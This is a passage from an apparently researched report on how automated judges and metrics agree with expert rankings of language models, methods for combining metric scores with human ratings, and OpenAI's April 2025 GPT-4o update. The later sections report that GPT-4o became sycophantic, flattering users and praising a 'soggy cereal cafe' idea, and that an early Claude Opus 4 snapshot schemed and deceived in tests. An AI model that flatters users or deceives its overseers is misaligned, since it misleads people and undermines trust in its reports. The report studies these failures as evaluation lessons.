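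Both rankings put Claude Fable 5 first, and the four pairs of models they ordered differently came from two swaps. The experts put Gemini 3.1 Pro second, with 64.4% of the available marks, and GPT-5.6 Sol third, with 59.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, as judge, put itself second with 56.0% and Gemini third with 52.9%. Lower down, two models two places apart switched positions, which accounts for the other three pairs. Foster and colleagues suggest that the judge may have favoured its own answers, but add that the two sets of answers also differed.

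The models were fairly easy to rank, since human scores ranged from 2.5% to 72.3%. Two were base models, which have had no post-training, and they rarely produced any analysis. Without them, the two rankings still agree on 101 of the remaining 105 pairs, or 96%.

A model's reputation may have inflated this agreement, because the experts could see which model had written each answer and the judge's records also contained the model's name. But the experts and the judge scored different answers, which would tend to lower agreement.

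One of the 132 agreements looks partly accidental. The experts scored the Instruct version of a model called Ministral 3 14B above its Reasoning version, by 34.9% to 29.7%, and so did the judge, by 27.9% to 19.3%. But the Reasoning version had failed to produce a readable answer in 35.5% of the judge's records, and each failure counted as zero. When Foster and colleagues left out the failures, Reasoning scored slightly higher with the judge, by 29.8% to 28.3%. That gap could easily be noise, but because both are versions of the same model, this pair resembles a developer's real choice more than most of the other 135 pairs do.

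A weaker judge with the same instructions was much less reliable. Qwen3 14B ranked GPT-OSS 120B second, whereas the experts and GPT-5.6 Sol both ranked it eleventh. One question was about a joke in which "number" could mean a telephone number or an item of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B invented a vinyl record and explained the joke as being about a track number. Qwen gave this answer full marks, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it zero.

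PersistBench provides weaker evidence of agreement. It tests whether stored facts about a user intrude on unrelated requests, and whether an assistant endorses the user's stored beliefs when it should answer objectively. A judge model decides which responses fail. To check the resulting ranking, six annotators gave 150 ratings covering eight of the 18 models, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry method to turn these into a human score for each model. The correlation between human scores and failure rates was −0.90 for intrusion and −0.88 for endorsing beliefs. These are negative because models with higher human scores tended to fail less often.

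If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a correlation of this size would mean agreement on about 85% of pairs of models. But with only eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation's size runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The 150 ratings also come to just over five per pair, which Pulipaka and colleagues warn is too few to estimate the gaps between models precisely.

A single unusual model can also produce much of a correlation. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces this point to work on translation by Mathur and colleagues. On PersistBench's test of stored beliefs, 12 of the 18 models failed more than 95% of the time, while GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the time. People also ranked GPT-5.2 first among the eight models they rated.

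### Lower agreement in translation and chat

For the 2025 translation contest, Lavie and colleagues tested dozens of automated measures. On the 14 language pairs with a professional reference translation, average pairwise accuracy was 0.85 for GPT-4.1, 0.78 for chrF, 0.70 for the learned metric COMET22 and only 0.52 for CometKiwi. A control measure that used the original texts but not the translations scored 0.48, so CometKiwi ranked systems little better than chance.

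Some of the disagreement arose because some teams had trained their systems on these metrics. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the systems unlikely to have been trained this way, mostly general language models and public translation services. COMET22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. A metric's reliability can therefore depend on how developers built the systems being compared.

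The 2025 systems may also have been hard to rank, because an automatic ranking had removed many of the weaker ones before people scored any translations. Ordering good systems is harder than telling them from bad ones. In a separate test on that year's human scores, the best of the three metrics later used for the 2026 pseudo-references had an average tau of only 0.29.

Gao and colleagues showed how much the rate depends on the evaluation method. They ranked 18 chat models using 12 judge models, two sets of questions, and several ways of asking for judgments and combining them, and compared each ranking with Arena's from July 2024. Tau ranged from −0.35 to 0.87. In the best set-up, GPT-4o gave each answer a score from 0 to 9 and the researchers averaged the scores. The resulting ranking put 143 of the 153 pairs of models in the same order as the public votes.

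On the same questions, Llama 3.1 70B got 139 pairs right when it compared two answers at a time, but only 113 when it scored answers one by one and the researchers averaged the scores. The researchers found that the open judge models tended to give most answers nearly the same score, so the candidates' averages differ little. All of these figures measure agreement with popular preference, since Arena's voters are not careful reviewers.

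### Why close candidates lower the rate

A measure that is equally accurate everywhere will still get more pairs wrong when the candidates are close. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of σ, and the automated score equals true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of e. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed,

pairwise accuracy = 1 − arctan(e/σ)/π,

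with the angle in radians. For an invented benchmark with an error of 3 points, the formula gives:

| Spread of true quality (σ) | Expected pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 95% |
| 10 points | 91% |
| 3 points | 75% |
| 1 point | 60% |

The builder of this benchmark could test it on a wide range of public models and truthfully report that it agrees with careful evaluation 95% of the time. A developer comparing versions that differ by about a point would see only 60% agreement, though most of the mistakes would matter little.

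Gao and colleagues found this decline in real data. They kept only the pairs of models that voters had clearly separated, then lowered the maximum rating gap allowed. With GPT-4o as judge on one question set, tau fell by 0.25 once the models in each remaining pair were within about 40 rating points of each other. That fall means the judge ranked another 12 or 13 of every hundred pairs incorrectly. At a 40-point gap, the better model wins about 56% of votes. Tau also fell sharply for nearly all the other methods.

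Noise in the votes cannot explain much of this decline, since the analysis left out pairs with overlapping confidence intervals. But the results for the closest models are uncertain, because the narrowest setting kept only 5% of the pairs, or at most eight.

The 2021 study by Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues suggests that many disagreements involve pairs of translation systems that people cannot reliably tell apart either. COMET, the best metric they tested, matched the human ranking on 83% of all 3,344 pairs and on 96.5% of the 1,717 pairs with a statistically significant human difference. These figures imply that it matched about 70% of the remaining pairs, which accounted for almost nine-tenths of the disagreements. The study is now mainly of historical interest because teams have since trained translation systems on COMET and similar metrics.

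In the TREC dispute, tau was 0.89 across all the systems but only 0.56 among the best 15. Assuming no ties, the judge model put about 150 of the 2,775 pairs of systems in the wrong order. About 23 of these were among the 105 pairs within the top 15, an error rate of 22%, compared with 5% for all other pairs. Some of the errors at the top may be noise, since the assessors graded only 27 queries.

A lead on an automated measure can be statistically significant and still too small to predict what people will prefer. Lavie and colleagues estimated that a lead of 1.5 points in GPT-4.1's scores has an 80% chance of being statistically significant in those scores. The lead has to be 6.1 points for an 80% chance that human scores would also differ significantly in the same direction. For BLEU, the figures are 0.87 and 3.0 points. These averages over 14 language pairs are only a rough guide, and the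 researchers say they do not replace human evaluation. But a developer whose new version leads by 2 points with a judge like GPT-4.1 has little reason to expect that human reviewers will notice a difference.

### Biases in the published record

Researchers probably publish striking reversals more readily than routine agreement, because there is little to report when a benchmark and a panel of experts choose the same model. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. The cases in the earlier sections therefore show that reversals happen, but not how often.

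Other incentives make agreement look too high. Someone who builds a benchmark with an automated judge needs to show that the judge can be trusted, and may choose it partly for its agreement with people. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several candidate judges with human scores and picked one that matched them well. Foster and colleagues tried two and recommend the one closer to the experts. These are sensible ways to choose a judge, but the winner's curse applies to the reported agreement, as it does to the 93% from Gao and colleagues, which is the best of 288 combinations of judge, questions and method.

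Developers have the most relevant data because they score many versions of the same model and sometimes have people review several of them, but they rarely publish those comparisons. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues are a partial exception, since they released their 2.3 million human judgments.

Most public studies compare finished models from different companies. These models differ in size, age and training far more than two checkpoints from the same run do. Gao and colleagues note that developers often use judge models to compare checkpoints fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but their 18 candidates were released models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Vicuna.

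### Ranges for particular cases

When models differ widely and a strong judge model applies criteria written by experts, the two rankings have agreed on 97 to 100% of pairs of models. This range comes from only two studies, LALA and *EuroExec*, which covered 151 pairs in total. The pairs within each study share models, so they provide less evidence than 151 independent comparisons would. Qwen3 14B, a weaker judge, did much worse on the same material.

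For translation systems like those in the 2025 contest, large general models used as judges usually agreed with people on 73 to 85% of pairs. Learned metrics agreed with them on roughly 50 to 72%.

The only direct figure for leading candidates is the 78% from TREC. Gao and colleagues' results point the same way, but they show how far tau fell among close models, not a comparable rate. Neither study used careful review of language models' answers, so 78% should not be treated as typical.

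No study in the table gives a rate for sibling checkpoints judged carefully by people, and the rates for public models cannot be assumed to apply. Siblings are closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank. But they also tend to write in similar ways, so an automated measure may overrate or underrate them all by about the same amount, which would not affect the ranking. In the formula above, both σ and e would be smaller, so pairwise accuracy could be higher or lower than it is for public models.

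## Using cheap scores and careful review together

Automated scores often misrank models of similar quality, and expert reviews usually cover too few outputs to tell the models apart. A developer can combine the two, using automated scores on thousands of outputs to make an estimate based on a few hundred expert ratings more precise. The result still measures what the experts measure, because the ratings are used to correct the metric's bias.

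### Adjusting a small sample of ratings

Suppose experts rate a random sample of n of a candidate's N answers, and a metric scores all N. Let ȳ be the experts' average, m̄ₛ the metric's average on the same n answers, and m̄ its average on all of them. The control-variate estimate of the candidate's quality is

estimate = ȳ + λ(m̄ − m̄ₛ),

where λ is the amount by which the expert score tends to rise when the metric rises by one point.

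The bracket estimates how much better or worse the sampled answers are, by chance, than the whole set. If the metric averages 80 on the sample but 78 on the whole set, the sample probably contains unusually good answers, so the formula lowers the experts' average. A constant bias in the metric has no effect, because adding ten points to every answer raises both of the metric's averages by ten.

When N is much larger than n, m̄ is nearly free of noise. The remaining noise comes from averaging y − λm over the sample, where y and m are the two scores for one answer. The variance of that average is

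(σ_y² − 2λrσ_yσ_m + λ²σ_m²) / n,

where σ_y and σ_m are the standard deviations of the two scores and r is their correlation across answers. The variance is smallest when λ = rσ_y/σ_m, and it then equals

(1 − r²)σ_y² / n.

The experts' average alone has a variance of σ_y²/n, and adding the metric multiplies this variance by 1 − r². A developer who is satisfied with the original precision can therefore collect 25% fewer ratings if r is 0.5, and 81% fewer if r is 0.9. With a smaller pool of automatic scores, the reduction is r²(1 − n/N).

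Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the metric's average on the unrated answers. It then adds the average of the expert score minus the metric score on the rated ones. If the metric averages 78 and the experts score 12 points below it, the estimate is 66. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives this basic version, which fixes λ, the weight on the metric, at 1. If the two sets of scores have the same spread and correlation r, the variance is 2(1 − r) times that of the ratings alone, so when r is below 0.5 the estimate is less precise than the ratings alone would give. Later versions avoid this by estimating λ from the data.

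### An example with two candidates

In this invented example, models P and Q each answer the same 10,000 questions. A metric scores all the answers, and experts rate both models' answers to 400 of the questions.

| | P | Q | P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric, all 10,000 questions | 78.0 | 74.0 | 4.0 |
| Metric, the 400 sampled questions | 79.0 | 73.0 | 6.0 |
| Experts, the same 400 questions | 66.2 | 65.8 | 0.4 |
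| Corrected estimate, λ = 0.8 | 65.4 | 66.6 | −1.2 |

If the experts had rated everything, Q would have scored one point higher than P. P scores higher both on the metric and in the experts' sample, and only the corrected estimate puts Q first. The metric overrates P, but it correctly shows that the sampled questions happened to suit P.

If the score differences have a standard deviation of 20 points on both measures and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the standard error is 1.0 point for the experts' result and about 0.6 for the corrected result. Q's corrected lead is about two standard errors. The experts would have had to rate about 1,100 questions to get the same precision from ratings alone.

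### How many ratings real metrics save

Real metrics are much less helpful than this one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studied six datasets from the WMT translation contests of 2022 to 2024. For each pair of systems, it calculated the squared correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, then averaged the result over all pairs. This average estimates the share of human ratings that a metric saves when a developer compares two systems.

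| Dataset | Best metric | Ratings saved | Saved with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

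Even the best of 25 to 35 metrics, chosen after the fact, never reduced the number of ratings needed by as much as a fifth. A current judge model may do no better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of about 55,000 human choices between two models' answers. If there were no ties and each side won about half the time, that agreement rate would correspond to a correlation of 0.37 and reduce the number of ratings needed by 13%.

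Metrics are worse at comparing two systems than at scoring one. Across all the metrics and system pairs, the average correlation with human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for single systems, depending on the dataset, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for the differences between systems. A metric can do fairly well on single systems by giving lower scores to passages that are hard to translate, but this does not show which system translated a passage better.

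Developers can often save more human ratings by having people rate both systems on the same passages than by using an automated metric. Gao and colleagues calculated that using different passages for each system would raise the variance of the human comparison by an average of 16 to 181%, depending on the dataset. In five of the six datasets, using the same passages saved more ratings than the best metric did.

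The metric that saves the most ratings may not be the one that ranks systems best. For Czech to Ukrainian, MetricX-24 saved the most ratings but ranked 11th of 25 on soft pairwise accuracy. A developer who plans to combine scores with ratings should therefore choose the metric by its correlation with human score differences on individual items. Even a negative correlation helps, because λ can be negative.

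The savings are modest, but the correction also makes the confidence intervals more trustworthy. With GEMBA, a metric based on a judge model, the 95% intervals from automatic scores alone contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined automatic scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

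With very few ratings, the usual significance test can still raise too many false alarms, because the developer has to estimate λ and several variances from the same small sample. In simulations with 20 rated items, its false alarm rate was as high as 12.3% instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%, so it is the safer choice for small reviews.

### The limit on what a judge can save

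*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows why a judge model is least useful for the newest candidates. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the key. Candidates A and B both get those 80 right. A also gets 5 of the other 20 right, and B gets 10. The key is wrong on those 20 questions, so the candidates lose a point for each one they get right. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

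A sample of correct labels can remove this bias, but the judge can replace only a limited share of the expert labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that r² is at most 0.5 when the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate's outputs are right. In that case, the judge can save at most half the expert labels, however many outputs it grades. They also proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples of pass-or-fail scores.

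The judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how close the judge comes to this limit. Suppose 90 of a candidate's 100 answers are right and the judge makes ten mistakes. If it rejects five right answers and accepts five wrong ones, it saves about 20% of the labels. If it instead rejects ten right answers and accepts no wrong ones, it saves 44%. A judge that accepts every answer is also 90% accurate but saves no labels.

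In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chat answers, the largest possible saving stayed below half in nearly every case. The main exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings were larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts, but they stayed below half for the strongest candidates. The models tested are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models a developer uses.

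The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the maximum saving rises to 75%. A developer comparing versions of a small, cheap model can also use a much stronger model as the judge.

Another way to correct a judge is to measure how often it passes good answers (t) and bad ones (f). Since its pass rate mixes the two, the true share of good answers is

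(judge's pass rate − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a judge passes 72% of P's answers and 70% of Q's. It passes 90% of the good answers from each model, but it passes 40% of P's bad answers and only 20% of Q's because P's are more persuasive. The true shares of good answers are then 64% for P and 71% for Q, so Q is better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these error rates in its estimates and allows them to vary between kinds of output. As with the control variate, the developer needs human labels for each candidate, because one candidate's error rates may not hold for another.

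Preference data can also correct the benchmark itself. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) learned a weight for each benchmark question so that the weighted scores would rank models by preference. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, none of which were used to learn the weights, the share of pairs ranked correctly on one measure of helpfulness rose from 54% to 78%. The preferences came from reward models rather than people, and with a different reward model the method did no better than the best single benchmark task. It also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 models could be enough, but choosing those 20 took information that a developer wouldn't have in advance. Few developers could therefore use the method to choose between their own checkpoints.

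### Where to send the ratings

A developer can also get by with fewer ratings by choosing which answers people rate. If two candidate models give identical answers to a question, experts don't need to compare them, and the developer can count the difference as zero in the average.

Suppose P and Q give similar answers to 70% of questions and clearly different answers to the other 30%. The experts' score differences have a standard deviation of 5 points in the first group and 20 in the second. The most efficient plan divides the ratings in proportion to each group's share times its standard deviation, so 63% go to the smaller group. This cuts the variance of the estimated average difference by 34% compared with splitting the ratings 70 to 30.

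The developer then has to weight each group by its true share. If P leads by 1 point on the similar answers and trails by 1.5 on the different ones, its overall lead is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.25 points. A plain average of the collected ratings would put Q ahead by about 0.6, which the developer might mistake for a rank reversal.

Ranking two candidates of similar quality takes far more ratings than ranking two that are far apart. The extra ratings are worth collecting only when both candidates might be the best, because the order of two poor models doesn't affect which model is selected.

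Dynamic sampling shifts ratings towards the leading candidates as results come in. With eight candidates and 1,200 ratings, an even split gives each candidate 150. A developer could instead rate 50 outputs from each, then 100 more from the best four, then 200 more from the best two. The total is the same, but the two finalists have 350 ratings each. However, a good candidate could be dropped after bad luck in the first 50. The gradual approach that WMT planned for 2026 reduces this risk because weaker systems still get some ratings.

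Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, combine dynamic sampling with judge scores for voting sites like Arena. They divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair of models, so a vote on a pair with a 2% chance counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 20% chance. Without these weights, the pairs shown most often have too much influence on the ratings, and the ranking can be wrong even with unlimited votes if people's preferences don't fit the rating formula exactly.

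The method also needs the site to keep choosing some pairs at random. A better judge means less random sampling, but Sargent and colleagues proved that some is always needed when the judge is imperfect. Their method favours comparisons that cost less to run, which cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations without losing precision.

### How many candidates to review

When developers use automated scores to decide which candidates people review, they also have to choose how many to send for review. The number depends on how far the best candidate leads the others and how large the errors in the automated scores are.

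Suppose there are 20 candidates, and each one's automated score equals its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows the chance that the best candidate reaches the reviewers if the other 19 are equally good. If some of the others are worse than that, the chance is higher.

| Candidates reviewed | Best leads by 3 points | Best leads by 6 points | Best leads by 9 points |
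|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 56% | 85% |
| 3 | 46% | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 61% | 89% | 99% |
| 10 | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

To have a 90% chance of keeping the best candidate, the developer would have to review 13 of the 20 if the best one leads by 3 points, 6 if it leads by 6, and 2 if it leads by 9. Reviewing 13 may not be worthwhile, since losing the best candidate would lower quality by only 3 points. The reviewers also have to recognise the best candidate, so the chance of releasing it is lower than the chances in the table.

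To use such a table, a developer has to know how large the metric's errors are. The developer can estimate this by having experts rate a few candidates from across the whole range of scores, including some that the metric would have rejected.

Human votes can also leave many possible winners. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the uncertainty range for the top model's rank ran from 1 to 29, so a developer who wanted to be sure of testing the best model would have needed a very long shortlist.

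### Problems that more scores cannot fix

All of these methods estimate the average score the human raters would give if they rated every output. If the raters are hurried crowd workers who reward confident answers, the combined estimate will more precisely measure how confident the answers sound. A developer can instead treat the crowd's ratings as the cheap score and correct them with a smaller sample of expert ratings. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies here too, so crowd ratings save little if the crowd is less accurate than the model it judges.

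Careful review can also miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 answers, a random sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing none. Automatic scores cover the answers outside the sample, but they help only if the metric can detect the failure. Even then, a single disastrous answer barely changes an average. The developer needs to search for dangerous answers separately and set a separate standard for what would block a release.

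The correction also goes out of date when a developer trains a model on the metric. Suppose an old version scores 80 on the metric and experts rate it 68, a gap of 12 points. After training on the metric, the new version scores 84. Subtracting the old gap gives 72, an apparent improvement. But training may have widened the gap to 18, in which case the new version's real quality is 66, worse than the old version's. Expert ratings of the new version would reveal this. They might also show that the metric's correlation with human scores has fallen, so the developer would need more ratings than before to get the same precision.

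## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI was deciding whether to release a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version did better in automated tests and trials with users, but some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI released it, found that it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began withdrawing it within days. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds accounts from employees, which differ from OpenAI's on one important point.

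### How OpenAI chose the version

OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one updated model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers built many versions of the April update with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.

OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a launch. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test requests that cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. In the "vibe checks", experienced model designers spent a lot of time talking to each new model. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, but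 also relied on taste. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers and how much they used ChatGPT.

The version that did best with users became known inside OpenAI as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The company has not published figures for any of these tests.

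### The reward from users' clicks

OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward in reinforcement learning. It believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That can happen without anyone changing the primary reward. Suppose, for example, that the total reward for an answer is a weighted average of the primary reward and a reward based on clicks.

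| Answer | Primary reward | Click reward | Total if clicks have weight 0.2 | Total if clicks have weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer earns a higher reward once the weight on clicks exceeds one-third, and training then makes such answers more common. If the weight starts at 0.2, a change that raises it by 0.1 does no harm on its own, but two such changes do, because they bring it to 0.4. OpenAI suspects something similar happened with the April update, which also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

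Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not explained how it turned clicks into rewards. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and rates the answer. Someone who has just shared a business idea may like being told it is brilliant more than a stranger reading the same exchange would.

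The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward, because it also relied on users' reactions to answers they had asked for. If training had made the model more pleasing at the expense of candour, the change would probably have appeared as an improvement in the A/B test.

### What the testers noticed

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

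The testers seem more perceptive in the employees' account. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it had said HH felt off. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy problem, apparently before the launch decision.

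Both accounts could be true if the testers' formal feedback mentioned only tone while the discussion of sycophancy took place on Slack. The difference matters because OpenAI's managers had a better excuse for overruling vague unease than for overruling a correct diagnosis. OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as vague, and employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. The messages would settle the question, but they are not public.

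### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day.

Complaints started at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and finished about 24 hours later.

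The previous version, GG, from late March, had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So even after the rollback, OpenAI accepted a known fault in behaviour to keep better results on things it could measure.

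### Many quick reactions against a few expert ones

Willison (2025) concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The conflict was mainly between many quick reactions from users and a few opinions from experts who had spent longer with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. It was only partly between machines and people, because A/B tests consist of human judgments.

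The users' reactions may have been accurate as first impressions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise that pleases someone on the first day can irritate them by the third. A larger trial of the same length would not have helped, because even a thousandth of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would be 500,000 people, enough to measure first impressions precisely.

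Lambert raises another possibility, that the new version was a better assistant for most requests and failed only at personal reflection and debate. It would then win an A/B test that averages over all requests, even if its failures were much more serious than its improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in use for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions, but they suggest that a small share of conversations can do a lot of harm.

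The case does not meet the criteria for a documented rank reversal. OpenAI has not published the margin by which HH won the A/B test, the number of testers or how many of them objected. There is also no record of the testers ranking HH below GG or the other finalists. A tester could find a model slightly off and still prefer it to the alternatives. The vibe checks also do not meet this report's definition of careful evaluation, because OpenAI describes no written protocol for scoring the models. The rollback is good evidence that the testers had noticed a real problem, although OpenAI decided on it after a public outcry rather than a second expert review.

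The lack of a protocol also made the testers easier to overrule. Lambert estimates that OpenAI's checks produced hundreds of signals, most of them favourable, and argues that researchers and engineers tend to trust what they can measure. If OpenAI had asked each tester which version they would release and why, and recorded the answers, managers could have compared a count of expert preferences with the A/B result, though they would still have had to decide which to follow.

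### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes. The most important was to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking a release based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing ...". It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and include known limitations when it announces updates.

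There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through on testing. Its system card for GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a sycophancy test and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. Outside testers also found GPT-5 safer. A team from Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

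Publishing a sycophancy score does not show that a bad score, or a tester's objection, can stop a launch. OpenAI does not appear to have published a case in which testers' objections led it to hold back a version that users preferred. It may have done so privately, since a developer has little reason to announce a model it decided not to release.

The commercial pressure to please users has continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In May 2025, Lambert wrote that user retention was not a concern for the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies. Even if that was true, it could give little protection against this pressure, because product managers can use retention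 to choose between the versions those people produce.

### Comparable cases at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic published a similarly frank account of its own problems, *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models had made some answers worse during August and early September. One sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users complained, but Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovered well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

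As in the GPT-4o case, people noticed a fault that the tests had missed. But Anthropic's model weights were sound, and the faults were in the software and servers that ran them. Even a perfect comparison of candidate checkpoints before release would not have prevented the problem. Continuous tests of the live service might have caught it sooner.

In another case, from May 2025, the outside tester Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived at high rates in test scenarios. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised against deploying that snapshot internally or publicly. Anthropic's own tests had found similar problems. Anthropic continued training and released a later version, in which its tests found the worst of this behaviour much reduced.

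The outside experts and Anthropic's own tests agreed about the snapshot, so this was not a rank reversal. Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about. The case is a better example of testing early enough to act on the result. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would follow such advice if its own tests disagreed.

Lambert mentions a possible conflict closer to OpenAI's. Many programmers thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worse than an updated version of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model hallucinated and behaved oddly. But these were informal opinions, and in METR's study of code review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by both the maintainers' decisions and automated tests.

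### Who reviews models now

Developers' own staff still decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the board can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to a progress report by OpenAI (2025). The company's leaders brief that committee on safety tests for major models, OpenAI said when it made the committee independent. The committee may not have had reason to examine HH, which OpenAI expected to be a fairly subtle update.

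Outside testers have also examined models before release for several years. OpenAI reported in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the results of outside testing as one input to its release decisions. Most of this work concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and OpenAI must approve what the testers publish. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that looked for deception and sabotage in GPT-5.6 Sol and compared it with pre-release checkpoints and other recent models.

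In autumn 2026, developers began to let outside assessors work inside their offices. Apollo had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, partly because outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

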